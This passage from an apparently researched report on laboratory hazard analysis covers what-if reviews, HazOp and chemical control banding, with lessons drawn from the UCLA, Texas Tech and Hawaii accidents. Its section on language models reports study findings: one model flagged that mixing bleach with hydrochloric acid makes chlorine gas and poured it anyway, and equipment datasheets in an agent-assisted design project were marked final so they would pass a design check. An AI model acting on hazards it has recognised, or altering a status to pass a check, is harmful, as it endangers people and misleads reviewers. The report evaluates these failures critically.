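Someone then collects background information and sends it to the team, including the properties of the chemicals, the pressures, flow rates and run times, and the equipment's hazards and safety features. A detailed diagram is perhaps the most valuable item, because the team can go through it one component at a time. The kind of picture can affect which questions people ask. The guide contains a schematic of an apparatus for drying solvents and a drawing of a rotary evaporator, which boils off solvent. The task force suggests that the drawing is more likely than the schematic to make readers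 think of a badly connected water hose, which can flood several floors of a building.

The team should include people who have designed, run or serviced similar equipment, colleagues who have done similar experiments, and newcomers, who may notice things that everyone else has stopped seeing. For a small experiment, the team may be only the one or two people who designed it, which saves time but leaves out anyone with a fresh view.

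The researcher who knows the experiment best takes the team through it step by step. At each step, the team asks what will happen if everything goes to plan, and what if someone opens a valve too early, the power fails or a flask breaks. They should assume that people will make mistakes, however well trained they are. For each question, the team records an answer, a probability, the consequences and a recommendation. If the risk is acceptable, they write "no action" so later readers know somebody considered it. A leader stops the team from trying to solve every problem during the review and can mark an item for further investigation. At the end, each action gets a named owner and preferably a deadline.

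One of the guide's examples is a hotplate that heats and stirs a flammable liquid. These are some of its rows, slightly reworded:

| What if? | Answer | Probability | Consequences | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses it on an unventilated bench | Vapour builds up and reaches a source of ignition | High | Extensive damage, downtime and costs | Use a fume hood |
| The fume hood's fan fails | Vapour builds up with sources of ignition present | Moderate | Harm to health | Make the hotplate switch off when the exhaust fails |
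| The hotplate supplies too much heat | The liquid passes its flash point | Moderate | Fire, damage, injuries | Let a temperature sensor control the hotplate |
| The stirring stops | Part of the liquid superheats | Very high | The vessel fails; fire | Let a temperature sensor control the hotplate |

Three of these four recommendations work even if nobody is watching the flask. The guide quotes Trevor Kletz, a safety expert with long experience in the petrochemical industry, who says this matters because people who know what to do and want to do it still "forget to do it", and more training will not change that.

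The probability column is confusing. The guide gives "very high" for a stopped stirrer and for a power failure, though neither happens every day. The ratings seem to describe how likely harm is once the fault occurs, so a team that ranked its work by this column could spend its time on rare faults. Recommendations can also create new problems. For example, if the stirring stops while the temperature sensor is in a cool part of the flask, the sensor may cause the hotplate to supply even more heat. A careful team would ask what-if questions about its recommendations too.

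### HazOp's guide words

Free brainstorming depends on what happens to come to mind. Hazard and operability analysis (HazOp) makes brainstorming more systematic by pairing guide words with process parameters. If a team pairs "more" with temperature, for example, it has to consider overheating.

HazOp began at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence says the chemical industry adopted it widely after a disaster at the Flixborough chemical plant in England killed 28 people. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, calls it one of the most structured techniques of its kind. In a full HazOp, an experienced team from several disciplines questions every part of a process and works out the causes and consequences of each credible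 deviation, along with the safeguards against it. Few bench experiments justify that much work. The American Chemical Society suggests adding HazOp's guide words to an ordinary what-if review, or doing a separate HazOp when the review has to be highly detailed.

The guide reprints a matrix that David Leggett published in 2012, with 13 parameters and seven guide words. This is part of it:

| Parameter | More | Less | No | As well as | Other than |
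|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Too much added | Too little added | None added | Additional chemical | – |
| Temperature | Higher | Lower | – | – | – |
| Time | Too long or too late | Too short or too soon | Missed hold time | – | Wrong time |
| Agitation | Mixing too fast | Mixing too slow | No mixing | – | Loss of agitator control |
| Protective equipment | – | Insufficient | Not used | – | Incorrect, such as the wrong glove |

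The other two guide words are "reverse" (e.g. liquid flowing backwards) and "part of" (e.g. an incomplete reaction). Leggett left more than 20 of the 91 combinations blank, and a team can quickly dismiss others that don't apply to its experiment.

Chemists can use the HazOp matrix to identify a failure without having seen it before. A chemist whose stirrer has always worked may never wonder what would happen if it stopped, but will have to consider it when the matrix pairs the guide word "no" with "agitation". The matrix is less help with anything its parameters don't cover.

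### Reviewing the Texas Tech synthesis

In a HazOp, a team looks for departures from a plan, but the Texas Tech students had planned to make 10 grams. If they had paired the guide word "more" with quantity, they might have asked what would happen if they accidentally made 20 grams. To find the real danger, they had to compare the planned batch with the 50 to 300 milligrams they had made before.

The students knew most of what they needed to answer the question "What if there is more of the compound?" They were studying it as an explosive, and 10 grams was more than 30 times as much as they had made in any earlier batch. Brown had also watched a PI hurriedly divide up 30 grams of another explosive. The students may not have known how badly a given amount could hurt someone, but either PI could have told them that 10 grams was far too much. They didn't need an experiment to find out, and making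 the larger batch would have been the most dangerous one available.

The students could not have answered the question "What if the compound is less wet than it looks?" They had seen small wet samples survive a blow, but they didn't know how quickly hexane would evaporate from a mortar or whether it would reach the inside of a lump. Applying the HazOp guide word "more" to time leads to the same problem, because Brown walked away from the mortar and then came back to stir again.

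Thermogravimetric analysis, which the laboratory already had, measures how a sample's weight changes with temperature or time, so it could have shown how fast a wetted sample dried. According to the CSB, the laboratory's protocol recommended 10 milligrams for this test, though people used closer to 20. The students could then have repeated the hammer test on samples that had dried for different lengths of time. If a partly dry sample had exploded, they would have known not to rely on hexane. Otherwise, they would still have needed an explosives chemist to tell them whether 5 grams was safe, because a large, lumpy batch can have dry patches that a small sample lacks.

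The students had no sound basis for answering the question "What if someone grinds the compound instead of stirring it?" Their evidence came from striking the compound, but a pestle also rubs and squeezes it. Explosives laboratories test sensitivity to friction separately, using very small samples. An experienced colleague might also have asked whether anyone needed to break up the lumps. But Leggett's matrix has no row for friction or grinding. The closest row is agitation, where Leggett's own entry for "other than" is a loss of agitator control, so a team would need some imagination to think of a mortar and pestle.

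The students could have answered the question "What if nobody wears goggles?" without a test or an expert. Brown had worn goggles while breaking up the lumps, so he evidently saw some danger to his eyes. But "wear goggles" would have been a weak recommendation, because he would have had to remember it when he came back for one last stir. A blast shield fixed in front of the mortar would have protected his face better, but not the hand holding the mortar. Using a smaller quantity would have protected both his face and his hand.

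The useful result of this review would have been two items marked "further investigation needed" and a rule to keep batches small until somebody had investigated them. But Brown probably wouldn't have marked them that way. He thought he already knew the answer, because hexane had always worked. If he had held the review with only the first-year student he was training, the student would have had little reason to contradict him. The review needed at least one PI or outside expert present.

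### When nobody asks the right question

The American Chemical Society acknowledges that a what-if analysis depends on having people with the expertise to ask the right questions. It correctly adds that the other methods have the same limitation.

Some accidents are hard to imagine in advance. In one of the guide's examples, someone walks into an empty laboratory without safety glasses. This can be dangerous, even though it seems harmless, because containers under too much pressure have exploded after everyone had left. In another example, researchers let nitrogen into a vacuum chamber and the pressure blew out a window. Someone looking only for dangerous chemicals would have missed this hazard because nitrogen is inert.

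One remedy, which the Society recommends, is to keep a list of standard questions and add to it after incidents at the laboratory's own institution and elsewhere. The CSB cites Zakzeski's proposal for an online database of near misses, which researchers could search before working with a new chemical or process. At Texas Tech, a search for explosives might have found the accidental 30-gram batch.

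Such a list can also narrow people's thinking if they see it too early. To avoid this, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on SWIFT, a structured form of what-if analysis, has the leader use the checklist to prompt the experts instead of handing it out. That seems sensible for guide words too, at least when the team includes people with enough experience to start without them.

A team can ask the right question in a what-if analysis or HazOp and still misjudge the answer. A group at Texas Tech could have asked what would happen if the compound dried out, agreed that this was unlikely within a few minutes, and written "no action". More guide words would not have prevented that mistake. Someone would have had to insist on evidence, or on a quantity small enough that a wrong answer would do less harm.

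### Language models as a source of questions

Large language models can produce long lists of what-if questions in minutes, and they have been trained on far more accident reports than any student has read. Several groups have tested how good these lists are, mostly for industrial processes rather than bench chemistry.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared HazOp worksheets that four models produced from the same engineering diagram with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid for the process. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, so the exact percentages are probably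 out of date.

Language models can now draft a HazOp quickly, but checking the draft takes longer. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that drafts about 200 rows in 20 minutes for experts to review. At one minute per row, an expert would need more than three hours to check them. Liang and Sin had few real industrial HazOps to compare the output with, so they relied on experts' opinions and on comparisons between workflows.

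*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes AI agents drafting the HazOp for an ammonia plant that they were also helping to design. The agents produced 72 scenarios and 46 recommended actions, and 59 of their 104 initial risk ratings were high or very high. No human HazOp team had met to review any of this work, and the agents' entries were all labelled as proposals. Such labels are only useful if they stay in place until someone checks the work. In the same project, a reviewer found equipment datasheets that had been marked as final to pass a design check, although the rules required them to remain drafts.

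Newer models still seem to rate risks badly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for cars. Each case involved a car unexpectedly accelerating or otherwise applying drive force. Given a few examples, the models nearly always identified who was in danger. But the best score for classifying the risk was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare risk classes count as much as common ones. The models classed 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, and asking them to write out their reasoning raised that share to 41.0%. The test covered cars rather than chemistry, and only one kind of malfunction, but it is still a good reason to use models for the "what if?" column and leave the probability and consequences to people.

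The evidence on chemistry itself is similar. Wang and Tyrin (2026) tested 13 models on *onepot-Bench 0* and found that the leading ones generally did well on basic properties of molecules. The models were much weaker at the practical judgement that experiments require, which the benchmark tests partly with unpublished laboratory data. This weakness is a serious limitation for research on new compounds, where the important facts may not be published.

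A model can also identify a hazard and still go ahead. *SayDo* (2026) reports tests of models that received unsafe instructions, some while controlling a simulated robot. In 73% of the cases where a model acted unsafely, it had flagged the hazard beforehand. One model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas, poured it anyway because the instructions called for it, and mentioned the gas in its report. A what-if review can likewise identify a hazard without preventing it if nobody follows up, so each recommendation needs someone responsible for carrying it out.

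How people use a model's list of hazards may matter as much as the list's quality. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reviewing such a list can make people worse at finding what it omits, because they adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. Their managers may also give them less time. Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work between people and a model, and advises teams to choose one for each activity rather than one for the whole project. In one of the four, people do their own analysis first and then ask a model what they missed.

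Siddique illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. If the person goes first, 15% remain. The model could find 65% of those, but Siddique assumes that the person's analysis reduces this by 30%, and that the person rejects 30% of the model's correct suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90

If the model goes first, the result is 68%, which is worse than the person alone. That figure assumes the reviewer keeps only about a tenth of their usual ability to spot a hazard the model missed. Siddique says nobody has measured these values in safety work, and a less pessimistic assumption could remove the disadvantage. The calculation also leaves out the time people lose on invalid suggestions, which was the main problem Lee and colleagues found. For a what-if review, having people go first still makes sense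 because it takes little extra effort, and the Ministry of Defence holds back the checklist for the same reason.

Models may do better with more structure. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a workflow that guides a model through the analysis and supplies it with relevant documents. In a small manufacturing example, the workflow identified hazards better than an ordinary chatbot and took experts less time than a workshop, but it found less than the experts did without it.

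None of these studies tested a model on a synthesis like the one at Texas Tech. A current model's output would probably have included a warning to Brown about grinding several grams of an explosive, since that danger is widely documented. It could also have included the question of whether hexane would reach the inside of the lumps. But the compound was new, so answering that question would still have required a test on a few milligrams or someone who knew explosives.

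## Control banding and Chemical Safety Levels

A what-if review can leave a team waiting for a test result or an expert's opinion. Control banding gives researchers precautions to take in the meantime. They sort the work into one of a few hazard levels, or bands, each with a fixed set of controls, so they only need to know roughly how dangerous the work is. Biologists have long used a similar system, with biosafety levels that run from 1 for harmless bacteria to 4 for viruses such as Ebola.

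### From drug companies to laboratories

Safety specialists traditionally measure how much of a chemical is in the air and compare the result with an exposure limit. Control banding was developed because most chemicals on the market have no such limit. *Qualitative Risk Characterization and Management of Occupational Hazards* (2009), a review by NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, describes the reasoning behind it. Workers may encounter a great many chemicals, but there are only four or five basic ways to protect them, so it may be enough to know which of these a chemical needs.

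Drug companies developed control banding in the 1980s and 1990s, when they were handling potent new compounds that had little safety data. Ader (2005) describes how five of them arrived at categories similar to the biosafety levels. Early work also came from Britain, where the Royal Society of Chemistry devised a scheme for assessing health risks in laboratories and others adapted it for industry.

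The best-known version is COSHH Essentials, which Britain's workplace safety regulator published in 1999, mainly for small businesses. British employers already had a legal duty to assess the risks of the chemicals they used. But when the regulator commissioned interviews with about 1,000 chemical users, only 35% of respondents had heard of the regulations behind this duty, and 19% really understood exposure limits. Many small firms just wanted someone to tell them what to do.

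A user of COSHH Essentials looks up the chemical's hazard band, how much they are using and how easily it gets into the air. Together, these determine which of four approaches to use: general ventilation, engineering controls such as local exhaust ventilation, containment, or specialist advice. A volatile liquid that is toxic to inhale needs engineering controls if the user handles millilitres and containment if they handle litres. A chemical that may cause cancer needs specialist advice at any quantity.

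This scheme covers harm from inhaling chemicals or getting them on the skin, so it would not have helped with the fire at UCLA or the explosion at Texas Tech. NIOSH recommended extending control banding to injuries and physical hazards. The American Chemical Society included fire and explosion in its own version, the Chemical Safety Levels (CSLs).

### How a band differs from a risk rating

To assign a control band, someone mostly needs to know which chemicals are present, how much of them there is and what people do with them. The band then determines the controls. Rating a risk requires an estimate of how likely an accident is, and whoever does it still has to work out which controls to use.

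This makes banding less vulnerable to overconfidence. The guide's linear scale rated Sangji's transfer as low risk because plungers rarely caused serious trouble. A band for the same transfer would depend on tert-butyllithium's tendency to ignite in air, no matter how many times Hurley had done it without serious harm. Kent State University's *Risk Assessment* lists the two methods as separate tools and notes that risk rating requires more training.

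Banding still involves judgement. The American Chemical Society wants safety staff to write the criteria and departments to describe their research, but the laboratory's supervisor makes the final decision. At UCLA and Texas Tech, that supervisor would probably have been the principal investigator.

### The four levels

To find a laboratory's level, the supervisor starts with a general description of the hazards, checks it against the chemicals in use and then reads off the controls. These are the main requirements in the version the task force prefers, slightly reworded:

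| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Consumer products; hazards like those at home | Teaching laboratories with a restricted range of chemicals | Most chemical research; only milligrams of pyrophoric materials | Novel or severe hazards, including explosives and pyrophoric materials |
| Training | Follow labels and warning signs | General laboratory safety | Specific to the laboratory | Entry only with experienced people |
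| Supervision | The leader knows what work is going on | Constant, or working alone within set restrictions | A colleague present, or working alone within set restrictions | A colleague present |
| Planning | Written plan for the process; no other chemicals | Written procedures, including safety | Written procedures that peers review | Written procedures that the supervisor reviews |
| Protection | Covered legs and feet | Eye protection as well | Lab coat as well | Flame-resistant lab coat as well |

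Level 4 also calls for daily self-inspections and ventilation designed for the particular operation. The American Chemical Society lets laboratories depart from the recommendations for local reasons, provided they write the reasons down.

Some of these rules apply to everyone in the room and others only to a particular process. For example, everyone who enters a laboratory at level 2 or above must wear eye protection, including cleaners and chemists who aren't doing anything dangerous at that moment. At Texas Tech, students decided task by task when to wear goggles, and Brown took his off when he thought he had finished. Under a room-wide rule, he would have had no reason to take them off until he left.

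However, applying the strictest rules to a whole room can be a burden. If one student uses tert-butyllithium twice a year, everybody else in the laboratory may resent having to be accompanied by an experienced colleague, which would give the supervisor a reason to put the laboratory in level 3 instead. One solution is to give the room a lower level and treat the dangerous procedure separately, since the Society allows a band to cover a room, a group or a process.

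The wording of level 4 has caused some confusion. The American Chemical Society's guide includes dangerous chemicals or processes "with well-established procedures", while Virginia Tech's *Chemical Control Banding Methodology*, which is adapted from the guide, has "without" instead of "with". The Society's version is safer, although the university's seems more natural because one would expect an established procedure to reduce the risk. Under the Society's version, nobody can use a good procedure as a reason to choose a lower level. Sangji's transfer had an established procedure, in Aldrich's bulletin, but she died doing it another way. In practice, the difference may not matter much for tert-butyllithium, because both versions separately list pyrophoric materials under level 4.

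### When nobody knows how toxic a chemical is

The American Chemical Society offers a second way to assign levels, based on data about each chemical. For immediate toxicity, a chemical belongs in level 1 only if its toxicity is known and its exposure limit is above 500 parts per million. Level 2 covers chemicals of known toxicity with limits between 10 and 500. Level 3 covers chemicals with limits below 10 and all chemicals of unknown toxicity. Level 4 covers chemicals with limits below 1.

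The rule for unknown toxicity is perhaps the most important one in the table. A chemist who finds no reports of harm from a new compound may conclude that it is harmless, even though nobody has tested it. Under this rule, the compound needs a fume hood, gloves, eye protection and a lab coat until somebody has evidence that it needs less. The rule also gives people a reason to do the tests, because if unknown chemicals went into level 1, a test could only make the work less convenient.

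But the Society doesn't apply the rule consistently. For long-term toxicity, level 1 is for chemicals with no known effects, which would include one that nobody has studied. For reactivity, level 2 requires only "no known incompatibilities" between the chemicals. If the worst column decides the level, as seems sensible, a completely untested compound would still be put in level 3 because of its immediate toxicity. But a chemical whose immediate toxicity is known to be low could be put in level 1 or 2 even if nobody had studied its long-term effects.

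Researchers who work with nanoparticles often face this problem, because a material can be much more toxic as tiny particles than in bulk. *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment* (Paik, Zalk and Swuste, 2008) introduced the CB Nanotool, a scoring system for this work. It gives each material up to 100 points for severity, based on 13 properties such as particle shape, solubility and whether the material causes cancer. An unknown property gets 75% of the points for a high hazard. A separate score covers how likely people are to be exposed.

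A material known only to consist of nanoparticles gets a severity score of 75, the top of the "high" range. The operation then falls in risk level 3 of 4, which requires containment, for example in a glove box. If one property later turns out to be a high hazard, the score rises above 75 and the operation moves to level 4, which requires seeking specialist advice. Paik and colleagues considered treating every unknown as a high hazard, but thought this would be too cautious and would burden the people managing the work.

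Adding up points has a serious drawback, though, because good answers can cancel out a very bad one. Suppose a soluble nanoparticle is known to cause cancer, as is the bulk material, but every other property gets the lowest possible score. Its severity is then:

7.5 (nanoparticle causes cancer) + 5 (bulk material causes cancer) + 5 (soluble) + 2.5 (lowest score for the bulk material's toxicity) = 20

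That counts as low severity. Griffith University's *Nanomaterials Control Banding Tool Risk Assessment Form* uses the same scoring, and under its matrix general ventilation would be enough unless exposure was very likely. A known carcinogen could therefore get weaker controls than a material nobody knows anything about. COSHH Essentials avoids this problem by letting the worst property decide the band.

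### How much tert-butyllithium is a lot?

The table of levels allows only milligrams of pyrophoric material in level 3, so it puts Sangji's transfer in level 4. The guide's glossary is less clear, because it allows "limited quantities" of pyrophoric chemicals in level 3 if the safety office approves, and reserves level 4 for frequent use of larger quantities. PIs and laboratory managers must set the limit themselves, but the American Chemical Society suggests that more than 5 grams of a pyrophoric material, or 150 ml of a 2-molar solution of tert-butyllithium, could count as larger quantities.

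These two amounts are not equivalent. A 2-molar solution contains 2 moles per litre, and a mole of tert-butyllithium weighs about 64 grams:

0.150 litres × 2 moles per litre × 64 grams per mole ≈ 19 grams

The second threshold is therefore almost four times the first. The gap would be wider if the solvent's weight counted, since the whole solution is pyrophoric.

Sangji planned to use 159.5 ml. Assuming her solution was 1.7 molar, the concentration in Cal/OSHA's early report, the calculation is:

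0.1595 litres × 1.7 moles per litre × 64 grams per mole ≈ 17 grams

That is about three and a half times the 5-gram threshold. Her solution exceeded the other threshold's 150 ml by volume, but was slightly under its 19 grams by weight because it was weaker than 2 molar. An accident summary from UC Santa Barbara gives the concentration as 1.6 molar, which would make the total about 16 grams, still between the two weight thresholds.

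In October, Sangji had used a third as much, or nearly 6 grams. A laboratory with the 5-gram threshold would therefore have needed stricter precautions from her first run, while one with the 150 ml threshold might have noticed a difference only in December. The lower threshold is better here, because each of her draws contained nearly 6 grams and one spilled draw was enough to kill her. The word "frequent" is also a problem, since she apparently did the reaction only twice in 11 weeks. Rare use may even be more dangerous if people get out of practice.

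Kent State University copied both thresholds into its definitions. A university that wants to use them would do better to choose one and express it in grams of the pyrophoric substance, so that nobody can change the level by diluting the solution.

Either level would have required more than Sangji's laboratory was doing. Level 3 requires a lab coat, training specific to the laboratory, and written procedures that peers have reviewed. Level 4 adds a flame-resistant coat, and the American Chemical Society also recommends practising before handling the dangerous material. Some level 4 precautions were already in place, since Sangji was working in a fume hood and Chen was in the room.

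None of the requirements mentions a syringe, a needle or a cannula. The written procedure was the best chance of correcting the transfer, and its value would have depended on who read it. At level 3, Ding or Roberts might have reviewed it and suggested a safer method. At level 4, the supervisor reviews it, and Harran might have missed some of the problems. A laboratory would be wise to keep the review by peers when it moves up a level.

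### Explosives at any quantity

The Texas Tech compound is easier to classify. The American Chemical Society puts explosives and potentially explosive compounds in level 4, the highest, with no minimum quantity, so the students' work would have been in that level from their first 50 milligrams. This is reasonable because even a small amount of a sensitive explosive can injure someone. But the work would have stayed in level 4 when they decided to make 10 grams, so the students would have had no new warning from the level about scaling up.

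The other requirements might still have helped. At level 4, a supervisor has to review written procedures, and both PIs thought even a gram was far too much. If the procedure had included the quantity, they would almost certainly have stopped the students. The Society also tells PIs to set an upper limit for high-hazard materials, though it leaves the number to them. The PIs at Texas Tech had set a limit, but only in conversation.

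The band contains nothing about grinding, however. The engineering controls for level 4 are fume hoods, local exhaust ventilation, glove boxes and enclosed reactors, which mostly keep chemicals out of the air. They don't include blast shields, probably because the method was first developed to protect people from toxic exposure. In *Control Banding as a Risk Assessing Tool*, Klane does ask whether a process involves grinding a solid, but only because grinding can create dust that people breathe in.

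The data-based method would have been even less useful to Brown. The Society's version has no entry for explosives, only for "high hazard reactions". Virginia Tech has added detonation hazards to level 4, but warns that the method does not cover hazards from processes or equipment. The method also has no rule for an unknown like the one at Texas Tech, where the students didn't know whether hexane would keep several grams of the compound from exploding. A rule like the one for toxicity would be to assume that a control does nothing until somebody has tested it at the scale in question. Under that rule, the students would have had to treat the wet compound as dry.

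### Do the bands protect people?

Researchers have tested control banding more than most methods of hazard analysis, though mainly as protection against inhaling chemicals. Much of the early evidence in NIOSH's review concerns COSHH Essentials. A 1998 study compared its hazard bands with official exposure limits for 111 substances, and for 109 of them the recommended control was at least as strict as the limit required. This suggests the bands rank chemicals sensibly, but it doesn't show that the controls work in workplaces.

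German researchers tested the scheme's predictions against 958 exposure measurements. Most fell within the predicted range, but some were higher, for example when workers applied adhesives or handled kilograms of powder. Very few measurements came from work with millilitres of liquid, so the study provides little evidence about research laboratories.

Jones and Nicas, at the University of California, Berkeley, got much worse results with an international version of the scheme. In workplaces that already had local exhaust ventilation, exposures were still above the target range in 96% of 163 measurements from vapour degreasing, which uses solvent vapour to clean metal parts, and in 55% of 49 from bag filling. Some of the ventilation may have been working badly, which would be a problem with the equipment rather than the bands, but workers would be overexposed either way. Anyone who uses control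 banding therefore needs to check that the controls work after installing them.

NIOSH concluded that control banding could be valuable, but that existing versions might need changes to suit the United States. It wanted more validation before widespread use, and warned that banding could not replace exposure limits, air monitoring or expert advice.

Later studies are somewhat more encouraging. In a workplace trial described in Safety+Health's *Adding to the risk management toolbox*, the model's assessments matched those of an industrial hygienist and the worksites 65% of the time. When they differed, the model was probably too strict in 71% of cases. In the rest, about one in ten of all cases, it may have been too lax. Participants also had trouble finding the information they needed and dealing with mixtures, which are common in research.

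*Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?* (Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci, 2016) reviewed studies of control banding in work with nanomaterials, using a literature search from July 2013. Only two studies from the 235 records met the review's criteria. Both were on the CB Nanotool, and together they covered 32 activities. The tool recommended the same controls as an industrial hygienist for 19 activities, stricter controls for nine and weaker controls for four. Agreement with an expert is useful evidence, but experts also have little data on nanomaterials and could be wrong in the same way as the tool.

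*A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool* provides stronger evidence because it reports air measurements. In all 28 activities, the tool's recommended controls kept exposure within established limits or background levels. The paper calls this an independent validation, which is a stretch because its authors work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Paik and Zalk developed the tool. The work also took place at only two research institutions, which may maintain their equipment better than a small company would. *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* (2016) is more cautious, recommending the tools as starting points and calling for better estimates of how well the ventilation works.

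None of these studies tested the Chemical Safety Levels, and none measured whether banding prevents fires or explosions. Some evidence supports using bands against toxic exposure, though it is mixed. For accidents like those at UCLA and Texas Tech, the case for banding rests on reasoning about what each level would have required.

### Procedure drift and new experiments

A laboratory's work can also change little by little until it belongs in a higher band, without anyone noticing. The American Chemical Society calls this "procedure drift" and recommends reviewing the banding plan every year and regularly checking each laboratory's level.

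A yearly review would have been too slow for either accident. Harran's group had been at UCLA for less than six months when Sangji died, and the Texas Tech students went from 300 milligrams to 10 grams in about a month. The Society also tells laboratories to revisit the assessment when the research process changes, so banding still depends on change control. A limit in grams makes a change in scale easier to notice, because a student can compare the limit with the amount planned for that day.

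The Society also warns that control banding suits laboratories where the usual processes and reactions are well established, and that unusual or highly dangerous work needs a more rigorous analysis by another method. Researchers can reconcile this with its advice elsewhere that banding can be a powerful tool when safety information is missing, though the two seem to conflict, by treating the band's precautions as a minimum. For example, a new explosive goes straight into level 4, and the students wear eye protection and flame-resistant coats from the first day, but they still have to do a what-if analysis before anyone grinds the compound.

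## Whether hazard analysis has made laboratories safer

Nobody knows whether hazard analysis has reduced injuries in university laboratories, because nobody counts all the accidents or all the people who work there. It is fairly easy to explain how a what-if review or a job hazard analysis might have prevented a past accident, but much harder to show that researchers use these methods, use them well, and get hurt less often as a result. Surveys suggest that many academic researchers still don't assess risk before an experiment. An explosion at the University of Hawaii in 2016 showed that people can discuss an experiment every week and still overlook its main danger.

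### How many researchers assess risk

Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, bring together results from several surveys. In one, Schröder and colleagues (2016) compared researchers in universities, government and industry:

| | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| Consistently wear a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
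| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Academic researchers did worst on every measure, but only 43% of the industrial researchers in this survey said they assessed risk. That is surprisingly low, since Undark's *Warning* (2016) describes hazard analysis as standard in the chemical industry. Its description may still be true of chemical plants.

In a small Canadian study by Ayi and Hon, 27% of participants said they never assessed risk before laboratory work. The other 73% did so at least sometimes, far more than the 18% of academics in the other survey. The surveys probably asked different questions, one about ever assessing risk and the other about doing it routinely. Neither figure is very reliable. Ménard and Trant give the Canadian sample size as 56 in one place and 85 in another. Both surveys also relied on self-reports, which tend to be flattering, but some chemists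 may think carefully about hazards without calling it risk assessment.

In Ayi and Hon's study, 88% of participants said safety was a high priority in their laboratories, and 59% rated the risk of their own work as low or very low. In another study that Ménard and Trant cite, half of the respondents did not look for or use safety information when they developed a procedure, although 80% thought the available information was good enough for assessing risk. Lack of information was apparently not the main obstacle, so a better guide would not have been enough to change what these people did. The National Research Council seems to have recognised this problem, since it asked the committee that wrote *Safe Science* for recommendations grounded in behavioural science.

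All these surveys concern risk assessment in general, so they don't show how many laboratories use the American Chemical Society's five methods.

### UCLA after the fire

UCLA had a stronger reason to change than most universities, and it kept records of the results. *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, 2014) describes what the university did. All three worked at UCLA, where Gibson ran the safety office, so they were evaluating their own institution.

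Cal/OSHA returned to UCLA in August 2009 and found that the university had still not put policies on protective clothing and adequate training into effect. It fined the university about $68,000 in February 2010 (Beck, 2012, *Tragedy at UCLA followed by requirements for protective gear*).

From 2010, inspectors checked whether each PI had completed an online hazard assessment. PIs had to update it every year and whenever the laboratory changed. Across the campus, 83% complied in 2011 and 88% in 2012, while the chemistry department reached 100%. The assessment lists a group's members, rooms and types of hazard, and the safety office uses it to place the group in one of four levels. Harran's group used pyrophoric chemicals, so it would have been in the highest level and had two inspections a year. But as Gibson and colleagues describe the assessment, it has no question about how anyone transfers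 such a chemical from a bottle to a flask. The high completion rate shows that UCLA had learned where many of its hazards were, which it had not known before the fire, but it is weak evidence that anyone had analysed a particular experiment.

The clearest improvement was in protective equipment. Unannounced inspections, which began in autumn 2010, found about 49 violations per 100 visits that year (124 in 255 visits), 24 in 2011 (52 in 221) and 7 in 2012 (67 in 898). Unannounced visits are a much better measure than a survey because researchers have no time to put on lab coats beforehand. But the visits started almost two years after the fire, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. UCLA also introduced training, inspections and new rules at about the same time, and Gibson and colleagues had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much the hazard assessments contributed.

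UCLA required a standard operating procedure for every hazardous chemical in a laboratory, and several researchers decided to throw out chemicals they no longer used rather than write procedures for them. Gibson and colleagues call this an unintended consequence. It made some laboratories safer, because eliminating a hazard is the most effective way to control it.

Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet established how the changes had affected UCLA's accident rate. It isn't certain that better behaviour reduces accidents, though it ought to. In a manufacturing study they cite, workers who thought more highly of the safety climate behaved more safely, but the safety scores had no significant correlation with the number of accidents. Ménard and Trant raise the possibility that protective equipment encourages people to take more risks, though they have no laboratory data to support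 it.

### The University of Hawaii explosion

On 16 March 2016, Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, pressed the on/off button of a pressure gauge, and the tank beneath it exploded. She lost her lower right arm, and the blast burned her face and temporarily damaged her hearing. The tank contained hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, which she was feeding to bacteria that can make raw material for plastics. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) gives the findings of an outside investigation that the university commissioned. It was published by the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, which the University of California founded in 2011 after Sangji's death.

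The group normally mixed the gases only as they flowed into the culture, so most of the hydrogen and oxygen stayed in separate cylinders. It also used a 3.8-litre vessel of mixed gas for small cultures. Ekins-Coward joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas. Her PI's original plan had one line for oxygen and another for hydrogen and carbon dioxide, but she and the PI later decided to mix all three gases in a 50-litre tank.

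The new tank was a much larger change than its size suggests, because the pressure was higher too. The small vessel usually ran at 3 to 4 times atmospheric pressure, including the atmosphere's own. On the day of the explosion, the tank was at about 9 times atmospheric pressure:

- small vessel: 3.8 litres × 3 to 4 atmospheres ≈ 11 to 15
- tank: 50 litres × 9 atmospheres = 450

The tank therefore held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas, in a mixture that could explode.

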